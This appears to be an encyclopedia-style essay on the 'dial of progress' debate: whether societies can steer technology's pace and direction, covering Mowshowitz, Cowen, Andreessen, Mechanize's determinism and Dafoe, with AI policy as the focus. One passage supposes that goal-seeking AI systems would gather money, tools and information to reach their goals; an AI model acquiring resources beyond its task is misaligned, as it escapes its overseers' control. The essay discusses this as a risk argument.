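# The Dial of Progress: whether the pace and direction of technology can be chosen, and what follows for AI

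## Pace, direction and the two meanings of the dial

The dial of progress is a metaphor for the belief that public debate has a single setting for all technology, so people can ask for more progress or less, but not for more of one kind and less of another. Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on AI and public policy, introduced the metaphor in his June 2023 essay *The Dial of Progress* to explain why some able defenders of technology were dismissing warnings about AI. He suspected they feared that any call for caution about AI would also hold back housing, energy and much else.

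The image of the dial raises an older question about whether societies can choose how fast technology develops and where it goes. The word "dial" suggests both a single setting and a hand that can turn it, so two different claims are easily confused. The political claim is that debate allows only one setting. The technological claim is that governments, firms and the public can change the pace or direction of a technology by deciding to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that scientists prepared for governments, assumes the technological claim for AI, since it describes today's decisions as shaping the technology's course. This assumption does not depend on the political claim, and one can accept either claim without the other.

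Mowshowitz accepts both, with reservations. He thinks the single dial "somewhat exists" in practice. He also thinks the best policy would combine general progress with a narrow exception for extinction risks, which makes sense only if a society could make that exception.

Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress and a leading advocate of more science and growth, is harder to place. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), he debated Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk Magazine*, who wondered whether people like him assumed that society has "one lever". Crawford answered that there is no single dial of progress and that people can and should steer which technologies they create. But he also complained that the wish to steer "quickly slides into generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress" in a field, and that this was happening with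 AI. He therefore rejects the dial as a description of technology but partly accepts it as a description of how people debate technology, although the slide he worries about happens within one field, not across all of them.

Others see many political choices but no way to steer the technology itself. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), the American senator Bernie Sanders spoke of AI in October 2025 as a force that acts on society from outside. He proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and public health insurance, all of which would help people adapt to AI without changing what engineers build. This reading is a little hard on Sanders, who also said that the new technologies should serve human needs, but the attitude is common enough. The historians Gabrielle Hecht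 and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in the same paper, observed that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences whether or not it is true. People who expect AI to arrive on its own schedule will ask for guardrails rather than changes to its design.

The political claim is also open to some doubt. One reader replied to Mowshowitz that most people want governments to regulate superweapons but don't think of them as "progress". If the reader is right, debate can allow exceptions, provided that people already class them as something other than progress. Much would then depend on whether the public comes to group advanced AI with weapons or with household appliances.

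### Pace, direction and restraint

The car illustrates the difference between invention, development and deployment. Invention is making a first working version, as Karl Benz did when he built and patented a petrol-driven car in the 1880s. Development is improving it, through better engines and brakes, lower costs and fewer breakdowns. Deployment is putting it to use, which for cars required factories, dealers, filling stations and roads, and took decades. The stages overlap, since makers learn from the cars already on the road.

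Pace is how fast people develop a technology or adopt it, and those two speeds can differ greatly. Engineers had battery cars running before 1900, but drivers adopted them in large numbers only in the twenty-first century. Direction is the choice of which technologies, or which versions of a technology, to put effort into. At the start of the twentieth century, buyers could choose a car that ran on steam, batteries or petrol. Most of the money and engineering then went into petrol cars, so they improved year after year while the other two kinds barely improved.

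Restraint is a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that one could have pursued. It can apply to deployment, as when a city closes its centre to traffic while carmakers go on improving their engines, or to development, as when a carmaker knows how to build a faster car and declines to. A country that builds no cars because it has neither steel nor engineers is not exercising restraint, since it could not have built them.

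Pace can also change without anyone choosing it. Crawford believes that technological and economic progress has slowed over roughly the past fifty years, and that public attitudes are among the main causes. In the Chicago Booth podcast episode *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, the Oxford economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that progress can even reverse when entrenched institutions block new ideas. If they are right, the pace of technology depends on public attitudes and institutions. But a slowdown that nobody intended is weak evidence that a government could deliberately cause one, or confine it to one field.

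Different fields also move at different speeds. Another of Mowshowitz's readers compared the half-century before 1960 with the half-century after it. In the later period, air travel had become cheaper but no faster, and homes still drew their electricity from fossil fuels, while computing had improved immensely. The reader meant this as a complaint about stagnation, but it also counts against treating technology as a whole as having a single speed.

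### What "slowing" can mean

A government or a firm that wants to slow a technology can do so in several very different ways. It can spend less, though the work will continue with whatever money others provide. It can shift the effort. If carmakers move their engineers from top speed to brakes, top speeds rise more slowly even though nobody has done less work. Whether that counts as a slowdown or a change of direction depends on which improvements one wanted. It can set a condition, such as a crash test that every model must pass before sale, which delays a model only for the length of the test if it passes, but perhaps forever if it keeps failing. It can also ban selling or building the technology, either for a fixed period or permanently. The researcher Katja Grace has drawn up a longer list for AI.

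People who say "slow down" may therefore want quite different things, and so may people who object. Crawford supports thorough testing of AI models before release, monitoring afterwards, and responsible scaling policies, under which a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. He opposes licences for chips or training runs, and any new agency with the power to approve each system before release. He would accept conditions that developers applied themselves, but he fears what a regulator would do with the same idea.

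A condition can also restrict deployment without restricting development. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Cyber, a model for computer security, only to customers it had approved (*Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). In testing, the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI limited who could use the model, but it had already built it and still knew how to build the next one.

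### How AI models are made

The AI models at issue are large networks of simple calculating units, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Engineers train a network on examples rather than writing its rules by hand. As the examples run through the network, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Over a very large number of examples, the weights come to hold patterns that the model can apply to new material.

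Three things make such a model more capable: more training compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training; better algorithms, which get more from each calculation; and more or better data. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the report on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

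The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into stages. Developers and data workers first collect and clean the training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, developers run the data through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with a broad store of information. In post-training, they refine the base model for particular uses. They may train it further on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Post-training takes less computation than pre-training but a great deal of human labour. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content, and release the resulting system. They continue to update it as they learn how it is used. Building a leading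 system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Rules on access to chips or data mainly affect pre-training, whereas labour costs and rules on cross-border contracts matter more where people label data by hand. Since early 2025, a growing share of the gains in AI has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer questions, and a smaller share from making models larger. A limit on pre-training compute alone would therefore affect less of the progress than it once would have. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", to pass on much of the teacher's ability at far lower cost.

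For AI, deployment includes use inside the company that built the model. A firm can keep a model from the public and still use it in its own research, so the number of public releases is a poor measure of how fast development is going. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 in the year to that point. The total includes both flagship models and light ones for routine work, and it leaves out any models the four companies used only internally.

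Those companies are among the frontier developers, which train the most capable models of their time. Their ranking changes often. PYMNTS reported that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to top the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles the index, placed the company second. Chinese developers are strongest in open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. In September, Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 highest among these.

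Effort within the field also goes in more than one direction. In the week that Anthropic took first place, according to PYMNTS, Meta released Muse Ember, a very cheap model for repetitive tasks that a larger model has planned.

### Four positions and where they part

Believers in one dial hold that public debate cannot manage exceptions, so supporters of progress should push for more progress everywhere, including in AI. Technological determinists hold that technology follows a path that human choices hardly change. Advocates of differential technological development hold that people can slow the technologies that raise risk and speed up those that lower it. Advocates of restraint hold that societies can slow a dangerous technology, or not build it at all, if they decide to.

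These positions overlap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed differential technological development in 2002, was close to the determinists on pace but disagreed with them on direction. Collier points out that Bostrom started from the belief that nobody can slow technology down, which left steering it as the thing to try.

Advocates of restraint and determinists disagree partly about what history shows. When a country gives up a technology, an advocate of restraint may credit the decision, while a determinist may answer that the technology was too expensive or too useless to have lasted anyway. Nobody can settle this by observation, because nobody can see what would have happened without the decision. With AI, even the default pace is unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four scenarios the OECD developed for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement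 than today's.

The case for one dial depends heavily on spillover, or how much restricting one technology slows others. Collier does not believe in the dial, but one of her examples could support it. She thinks that Americans in the 1970s extended a reasonable fear of nuclear weapons to nuclear power, and that overregulating power plants was a terrible mistake. If spillovers of that size are common, a narrow rule on AI will slow far more technology than its text suggests, but if they are rare, fear of slowing progress as a whole is a poor reason to oppose the rule.

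A society that could slow one technology without slowing others would still have to ask whether the delay was worthwhile. Delay postpones cures and income along with accidents, and its value depends on how grave the danger is and what people do with the time.

The delay would also have to hold, and the way AI is built makes that easier in some respects and harder in others. Frontier developers are fairly easy to find, because few organisations can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model or gather a hundred thousand specialised chips without anyone noticing. But distillation and downloadable weights spread much of their models' ability well beyond them, and a company that has stopped releasing models can keep training them where no outsider is watching.

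## The view that there is one dial and it should be turned up

Mowshowitz wrote his essay because two people he admired, Tyler Cowen and Marc Andreessen, had published arguments about AI within days of each other that he found bizarrely weak. Cowen is an economist at George Mason University who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, and Andreessen is a venture capitalist. Neither mentioned a dial, and both gave their own reasons for pressing ahead with AI.

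### What Cowen and Andreessen argued

Cowen was responding to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issued at the end of May 2023. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many executives and engineers at leading AI companies signed it. In his Bloomberg Opinion column *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, Cowen predicted that the statement would meet more backlash than agreement. He thought the word "extinction" would shift the issue from ordinary regulators to national security officials, whose priority is to defeat foreign adversaries. Those officials doubt that anyone would police China or Russia under a treaty limiting AI. The more powerful AI sounded, the more they would insist on American superiority, and therefore on faster research.

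His other complaints were about presentation. People would ask why the signatories kept building something they feared. Most of the best-known names came from the West Coast, so a congressional aide would wonder where the community bankers and car dealers were. The statement also recommended nothing, whereas scientists who spotted an approaching asteroid would surely have ideas about deflecting it. Cowen didn't believe that AI was on course to cause extinction. But when he excerpted the column in Marginal Revolution's *Where the AI extinction warning goes wrong* (2023), he added that his arguments didn't depend on any particular view of the risk.

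Cowen expected alarm about AI to speed AI up. That prediction doesn't require a dial, and someone who believes in one dial would expect the alarm to slow technology in general.

Cowen had set out his wider view in March 2023, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on Marginal Revolution. He wrote that most living Americans have known only American dominance and an absence of radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring such change. He argued that nobody can foresee the results of a change that large. The first people to see a printing press had no idea that it would help bring about the scientific revolution or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet anyone replaying history would keep the press. Cowen therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", treating every specific forecast, including extinction, as unlikely. He also suspected that long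 arguments about the future lead to pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a functioning society.

He anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that people can't stay on the ground, because the old stability is ending anyway and the choice is between upheaval with the benefits of AI and upheaval without them. He saw no prospect of international cooperation and preferred American leadership to waiting for a Chinese version of the same problem. He supported work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it, but he opposed coercion. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen passed on a summary of his position in which the worriers were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that was far from certain.

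In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked Cowen's agnosticism. He accused Cowen of moving from "we cannot predict anything" to "it will be fine" without an argument. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long starship approaching Earth, he argued, not knowing what its crew wanted would reassure nobody. Precedents don't settle the odds, because one person can point out that no major invention has yet killed humanity, and another that more intelligent human species repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and complained that Cowen would call it only a "distant possibility".

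Alexander is right that not knowing the odds doesn't make them low. But his criticism doesn't refute Cowen's answer about the plane, because the size of the risk matters much less if nobody can delay AI. Cowen offered little support for that premise beyond the recent failures of international institutions.

Andreessen (2023) went much further, calling the development and spread of AI a moral obligation in an essay that his firm, a16z, published on 6 June. He argued that AI would extend human intelligence, the source of nearly everything people have achieved, and so help with problems from developing new medicines to addressing climate change. He dismissed the fear of AI as a moral panic like earlier ones about electric lighting, cars and radio, although he conceded that a panic can start from a legitimate concern.

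Andreessen used Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, to explain who profits from such panics. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because they sold illegal drink. He argued that the bootleggers always win, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail" but the banks captured the resulting law, the Dodd-Frank Act, and are now far larger. He believed the same was happening with AI regulation, where people with sincere worries were giving cover to companies that wanted protection from competitors.

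Andreessen considered the idea that AI might decide to kill people a category error. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no more wishes than a toaster. He took misuse by criminals and hostile governments seriously, but thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. He saw Chinese dominance of the technology as the greatest danger, so he thought America should drive AI into its economy as fast as it could.

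He came closest to the one-dial view when he wrote about censorship. He argued that once a framework exists for restricting even the worst content online, officials and activists keep demanding more restrictions, so the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". But he was describing restrictions growing within one field, and didn't say that they spread to others, for example that rules for AI would make it harder to build houses.

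### A theory about motives

Mowshowitz inferred the dial from how poor he thought these arguments were. He reasoned that such able people must be choosing their words for their effect on the public mood. The economist Russ Roberts, interviewing him on the podcast EconTalk in June 2023, pointed out that this comes close to attacking the person instead of the argument. Roberts said that perhaps Cowen and Andreessen meant what they wrote and the arguments were good.

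Mowshowitz replied that Andreessen, at least, had not addressed the case against him. Developers were already adding software to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to make it pursue goals, because people find goal-seeking systems useful. Gathering money, tools and information would help such a system reach its goal, whether or not it is alive. This is a fair criticism of the toaster comparison, but a bad argument is weak evidence of a hidden strategy, since clever people also make bad arguments they believe.

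According to Mowshowitz, Cowen did not think the theory described what he was doing, and Mowshowitz and Cowen planned to talk. Mowshowitz had not seen Andreessen respond to the theory. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a point-by-point reply to Andreessen's essay, Andreessen blocked him on Twitter.

Commenters on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog suggested other explanations. One thought that Cowen and Andreessen were reasoning backwards from a conclusion they liked. Another guessed that Cowen was covertly coaching the worriers to find better talking points. Mowshowitz rejected that idea because advice such as recruiting car dealers in Republican states would not have improved anyone's argument. On EconTalk, he moved towards the simpler explanation that economists who have spent their careers watching regulation do harm oppose it as a rule of thumb, and that this rule has usually served them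 well.

Cowen (2025) later gave a separate reason to expect gradual change. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* points to "cost disease", the tendency of less productive sectors to take up a growing share of the economy. Many of those sectors are governmental or subsidised, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI slowly and use it badly. None of this requires a hidden belief in a dial, so the theory is doubtful as a description of the two men's motives. But somebody could hold the view it describes, so the view still deserves an answer.

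### From one restriction to the next

Mowshowitz told Roberts that every new permit or licence strengthens the people who favour caution, because it changes what everyone regards as normal. If a hairdresser needs a licence, it becomes harder to explain why anyone else should work without one. On this argument, winning a sensible restriction in one field makes a foolish restriction in another slightly more likely. Freedom spreads in the same way, because people who see the benefits of building things come to expect to be allowed to build more.

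In this view, the United States has gone a long way towards requiring permission for everything. Mowshowitz cited the investor Peter Thiel's distinction between the world of atoms, where rules have made it hard to build, and the world of bits, where people can still try things. Talented people who would have liked to build power plants went into cryptocurrency instead. By 2023 AI was one of the few large fields still advancing at nearly full speed, and it seemed able to restart growth in the others. For someone who thinks the alternative is stagnation and decline, restricting AI could mean giving up the last good chance to avoid them.

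Any proposal then loses its detail in politics. A researcher may ask for a narrow rule against extinction risks, but the public hears only that AI is bad, and legislators write a different rule. Mowshowitz expected believers in the dial to predict that the resulting rules would favour established companies and hinder everyday uses of AI while leaving the dangerous work alone. He expected them to predict that the rules would also add to the general habit of obstruction outside AI.

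A person who accepts all this should support progress publicly and judge each statement by how it affects public attitudes toward progress, regardless of whether it is accurate. They can still work on extinction risk, but only quietly, through private research or conversations with officials.

Roberts thought "control" might be a better name than "progress" for what the dial measures. Some people are uneasy when nobody is in charge, and they favour control whether or not it achieves anything, much as people tell pollsters they want more spending on education without knowing how much the government already spends. Mowshowitz agreed that hardly anyone says they oppose progress. People say they favour safety or responsibility, and they often have a good argument in the particular case.

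### The Covid precedent

The best evidence that Cowen has ever thought this way comes from the pandemic. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed letting small groups of volunteers deliberately infect themselves and then isolate, so that immunity would build up at a controlled pace. Cowen had linked Hanson to the Netherlands' weak lockdown, and Hanson protested that he had never argued for letting the virus run wild. Cowen answered that Hanson's proposal would have that result in practice, because everything passes through politics and governments can send only very blunt messages. When Hanson asked whether merely allowing volunteers to do this would lead governments to let the pandemic run wild, Cowen said yes.

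This is very close to the dial, applied to a single subject. Mowshowitz thought it described much of what followed, with one side always demanding more precautions and the other always fewer. Roberts said he had stopped at three vaccine doses because he judged that a healthy man had little to gain from a fourth, and that a stranger at a party took him for a Trump voter who opposed vaccines.

But the pandemic is also evidence against a single dial. Advice on masks, surfaces and outdoor gatherings became more sensible over time, and Mowshowitz credited the people who kept supporting good precautions while opposing pointless ones. A commenter on his blog remembered that the two camps took a while to settle on positions on masks and vaccines, and that Donald Trump's support for vaccination never fitted the pattern. Another reader blamed officials for oversimplifying. This reader thought officials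 assumed that people couldn't follow anything complicated, so they said masks didn't work instead of explaining that masks were scarce and hospitals needed them first.

Mowshowitz added a harder case, in which someone had good evidence of a 50% chance that Covid would mutate into a threat to human survival unless the world suppressed it. Only a bold research programme combined with real suppression could work. Slightly stricter lockdowns would barely help, and joining the side that wanted more precautions might make things worse. He asked what that person should have done and left the question open. The question is awkward for him too, because he believes that AI needs carefully designed measures and that general hostility to AI won't produce them.

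### How much spillover the argument needs

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that a rule on AI averts an expected harm H, which is the size of the harm multiplied by how much the rule reduces its probability. The rule forgoes a benefit B within AI. It also costs a share s of V, the value of progress in all other fields, so s measures the spillover. The rule is worth having only if

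H > B + sV

Let H be 10, B be 2 and V be 100, in any common unit. The rule then breaks even when s is (10 − 2) / 100, or 8%.

| Spillover (s) | Total cost (B + sV) | Net result (H minus cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | +8 |
| 4% | 6 | +4 |
| 8% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 22 | −12 |

The same rule is well worth adopting if it affects only its own field, but a serious mistake if it also holds back a fifth of progress everywhere else. The break-even point also depends on the size of the danger. If H were 50, the rule would be worthwhile until spillover reached 48%. Extinction would end progress in every other field too, so a rule that cut its probability by ten percentage points would avert a loss of about 10 from V alone, not counting the lives.

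Cowen's and Andreessen's published arguments mostly concern terms other than s. Andreessen thinks the harm from killer AI is imaginary and the benefit of AI enormous, so for him a rule against it fails even with no spillover. His argument about bootleggers, if true, lowers H. If large companies shape the rule so that it averts only 3 units of harm instead of 10, the break-even point falls from 8% to 1%. But the obvious remedy for a captured rule is a better rule. Spillover would count against even a well-written rule, so it is the only part of the case that could persuade someone who thinks the danger is serious and the rule is sound. Mowshowitz's imagined believer in the dial thinks both, so the believer's case depends on the size of s.

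None of the participants estimated s. Collier's example of nuclear power is a single case and gives no figure for AI. The size of s presumably also depends on the rule, since limiting the few largest training runs affects far fewer people than requiring a licence for every business that uses a chatbot.

Promoting progress in one area might even hurt it in others. Mowshowitz told a commenter, in an exchange about immigration, that talk of going too far produces a backlash against that issue and against progress generally. If he is right, a disaster caused by AI could produce a much larger backlash of the same kind, and a rule that prevented the disaster would protect other technologies from that backlash.

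Hanson reaches the same practical conclusion as the believers in the dial, but with a different view of what counts as harm. According to Mowshowitz, Hanson wants progress turned up as far as it will go and expects machine-based beings to replace biological humans. Mowshowitz would call that extinction, but Hanson regards the machines as our descendants and thinks the alternative would be worse. In the comments, Hanson objected to the word "extinction", asking whether our ancestors of a million years ago are extinct because we differ so much from them. Mowshowitz answered that Hanson expected the change to take far less time than that, and rewrote the passage to say that the machines would mostly not share human values. Hanson thought "mostly" was too strong. Measuring spillover could not resolve their disagreement, because it is about whether the replacement would be a loss.

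### Two dials and an offer to trade

If Mowshowitz had only one dial, he would turn it up as high as practically possible. He accepts that this might get everyone killed. But he thinks a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions, including about AI, because its people would have more to protect and feel less desperate.

He would prefer two dials, one for AI capabilities and one for everything else. If houses, power plants and medicines were all advancing quickly, he argues, fewer people would see AI as the last hope for growth, and more would tolerate caution about it. One commenter replied that trying to turn up the second dial is hopeless, because it requires millions of people to cooperate and comfortable societies have grown afraid of risk, whereas one person in a basement can still advance AI. This is a serious objection, although frontier models are trained by companies,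 not by individuals in basements.

Mowshowitz mainly objects to treating arguments as soldiers, which means defending any claim that helps one's own side and attacking any that hurts it, with little regard for whether it is true. He can see why people do this when they think the stakes are high and nobody is listening to the details. He asks them to stop anyway, because protection against a dangerous AI will depend on those details.

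He then offered the believers in the dial several trades:

- Both sides would discuss openly how far the one-dial theory is true. If it is true, he reasoned, most of the public will ignore so subtle a discussion, and it will do no harm.
- People worried about extinction would concentrate on private, targeted work with AI companies and officials, and the believers would support it in private.
- The worriers would ask less often for a slowdown and more often for heavy investment in safety. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had suggested matching each unit of effort spent on making models more capable with a similar amount spent on keeping them safe.
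- The worriers would campaign harder for housing, energy, immigration and science. The believers would shift their attention to those fields too, and would decline to discuss extinction in public instead of using arguments they knew to be bad.

Many of the people worried about AI already agree with Cowen and Andreessen about housing, so they give up little by campaigning on it. Mowshowitz told Roberts that the people who had worried about AI longest tended to favour growth elsewhere, and that polls showed almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats on AI. Those worriers, at least, can support growth in general and make an exception for AI. They are an unusual group, though, and the dial is meant to describe how everyone else thinks.

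Experts may not be able to go on working quietly. One reader warned that a mass movement against AI could arise whether or not the experts wanted one, and that it would be cruder if they stayed out of it. Another thought the theory gave clever people an excuse to manipulate the public into a future most people would reject.

The believers' conduct also affects the size of the spillover. Mowshowitz said of the pandemic that politicians have a reason to choose the sensible version of a policy only because some people will support it and oppose the foolish version. If the most capable defenders of technology refuse to support any rule on AI, people who care less about housing and energy will write the rules, and those rules will be more likely to do the wider damage the defenders fear.

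## The view that the path of technology is fixed

Technological determinists think caution has almost no effect on technology, whereas people who believe progress has a single dial fear calls for caution because they think enough of it would slow everything.

The boldest recent version of this view comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where banning some technologies and pushing others can put barriers in the water's way but can't keep it from reaching the valley floor.

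### The argument from Mechanize

Barnett and colleagues begin with the "tech tree", a term from strategy games for a chart showing which inventions unlock others. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before learning to generate it. They argue that people discover this tree rather than design it.

Part of their evidence is that inventors often reach the same result at about the same time without knowing of each other. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom they quote, thought that independent multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries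 needed explaining. For AI, they estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

They also point to societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies eventually find it.

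Countries have held some technologies back, but the Mechanize founders argue that this is easy when a substitute exists, as coal and gas did for nuclear power. They think the real test of control is a technology that does something nothing else can do. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years as the software spread online. The founders accept that human cloning looks like an exception. But they argue that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a real advantage, so one generation's abstention is little evidence that countries can hold it back.

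People who hold this view expect AI to be very hard to hold back, because a machine could in principle do any task. Someone using a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They therefore expect machines that replace workers to outcompete tools that assist them, and any country that refuses to adopt AI to fall far behind.

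Their last claim, that people should welcome full automation, gets much less support. They expect material abundance, medicines that greatly extend life, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. But Matthew Barnett, one of the three, guessed earlier in 2025 that wages had about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Mechanize expects redistribution to keep people comfortable anyway. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, quotes Barnett's figures in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay. He doubts that governments and owners will go on supporting people whose work they no longer need.

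These determinists also claim that automation is desirable. They describe the only real choice as whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it, and they end by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Drago takes the recruiting as a sign that they don't believe their own thesis, since nobody needs to work for something inevitable. But a person can think an event is certain and still want it sooner. On that view, only the outcome is fixed, and people can choose the pace, at least by speeding it up.

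### Older versions

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a paper listing nearly 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) places Ogburn among the first academics to study technological innovation systematically. He thought simultaneous inventions arose from the tools and knowledge a society already has. New inventions build on older ones, so a society with more tools and knowledge will invent more often, and Ogburn (1923), in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, likened the growth to compound interest. On this account individual genius matters less than it seems to; if Bell had died young, Gray or somebody else would soon have invented the telephone.

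In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that technology develops in a single fixed sequence, and that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it is the next stage. As evidence he cited simultaneous invention, the absence of great leaps (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500) and the fact that scientists can often predict the general capabilities of technology decades ahead.

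He also explained why technology should develop in a sequence. People can't build what they don't yet understand, and they also need the means to make it. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that does useful work needs large iron cylinders cast fairly accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit. Industrial machinery therefore wasn't possible until there was a metalworking industry. Many other trades also had to change their products to suit the new machines, and this required specialised firms and slowly accumulated capital.

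Heilbroner claimed far less than Mechanize does. He thought an ordered progression was plausible enough to deserve more research, but said his evidence was far from proof. He called his view of how machines affect society "soft determinism", borrowing the phrase from William James. Even his starting point, Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, is open to doubt. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because central water-mills made it easier to extract dues.

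Heilbroner also expected determinism to be temporary. He tied it to a period in which markets and science were driving technical change but the means of guiding it were still rudimentary, and he thought it would last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. If he was right, the path looks fixed partly because the institutions for guiding technology are weak, and people can build stronger ones. A determinist can fairly reply that building them might take a century, while advanced AI may be only a decade or two away.

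The most careful claim about where technology ends up is Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. It is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture doesn't specify when or in what order, so Bostrom could hold it and still propose differential technological development, which only requires that people can change the order.

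### How free choices can lead to one result

The conjecture also gives no mechanism, and "people will keep trying" is a weak explanation. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and later joined Google DeepMind to direct its work on frontier safety and governance, offers a better one.

Dafoe was trying to reconcile two pictures of history. Scholars who study an invention closely find competing ideas and many dead ends. Nothing settled the shape of the bicycle in advance, for example. Over centuries, though, buildings get taller, materials last longer and transport gets faster, with a regularity that no one planned. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that close study of decisions is poorly suited to explaining those long trends, and that many historians had wrongly dismissed the trends along with the determinists.

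Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technology. He is replying to an old argument against determinism, which holds that technology only gives people an option. Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one adopts it and gains an advantage, the others come under pressure to copy it, and those that refuse may lose their resources to the adopter. Even if every group can choose freely, most of those that survive repeated competition will be using the technology.

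The pressure takes time to build, and it builds faster when the advantage is larger. Suppose two countries start out equal in size, and the one that adopts the new technology grows by a fraction r relative to the other each year. After t years, the adopter is (1 + r)ᵗ times as large as its rival.

| Yearly gain on the rival | Adopter's relative size after 20 years | Time until it is twice as large |
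|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times | about 70 years |
| 3% | 1.8 times | about 23 years |
| 10% | 6.7 times | about 7 years |

These invented figures show why the argument is much stronger for some technologies than for others. A country can tolerate the first gap for a generation but can't ignore the last one for long, and the Mechanize founders expect AI to produce very rapid growth. However, the pressure begins only once someone develops the technology, so if the few groups able to do so all hold off, none falls behind.

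Competition also selects for what helps a group prevail, which need not be good for the people in it. Dafoe gives the example of farming societies, which spread over most of the world even though evidence suggests that the median person's health and welfare fell for a long stretch between the adoption of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. This is a difficulty for Mechanize's position. If full automation is coming because it is competitive, that is not a reason to welcome it.

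Dafoe thinks effort can still make a difference, but he warns that a system may revert when people try to change it, much as the German and Japanese economies returned to their pre-war paths within a decade of being devastated. He therefore wants reformers to put their effort where the result will last. He also thinks the ideas and character of a few people can matter enormously at critical moments, which is partly why he went to work at an AI company.

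### What a simultaneous invention proves

Barnett and colleagues use the jet engine as one example. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. They worked independently, so a government that stopped one of them would not have stopped the jet. The coincidence is good evidence that jets were hard to prevent once engineers had the parts and the idea.

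The jet engine is weaker evidence that the date of an invention is fixed. Whittle applied for a patent in January 1930, but the Air Ministry declined to fund the work, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he couldn't afford the £5 fee. Private backers came forward only in 1936, the year von Ohain joined the aircraft maker Heinkel. With official money from the start, Britain might have had a jet several years earlier, though probably not seven, because the available alloys could barely stand the heat even in 1937. Without the private backers, it might have come later. We can't judge how much later from the fact that the two men succeeded within weeks of each other, because the same demand for faster aircraft was hurrying engineers in both countries.

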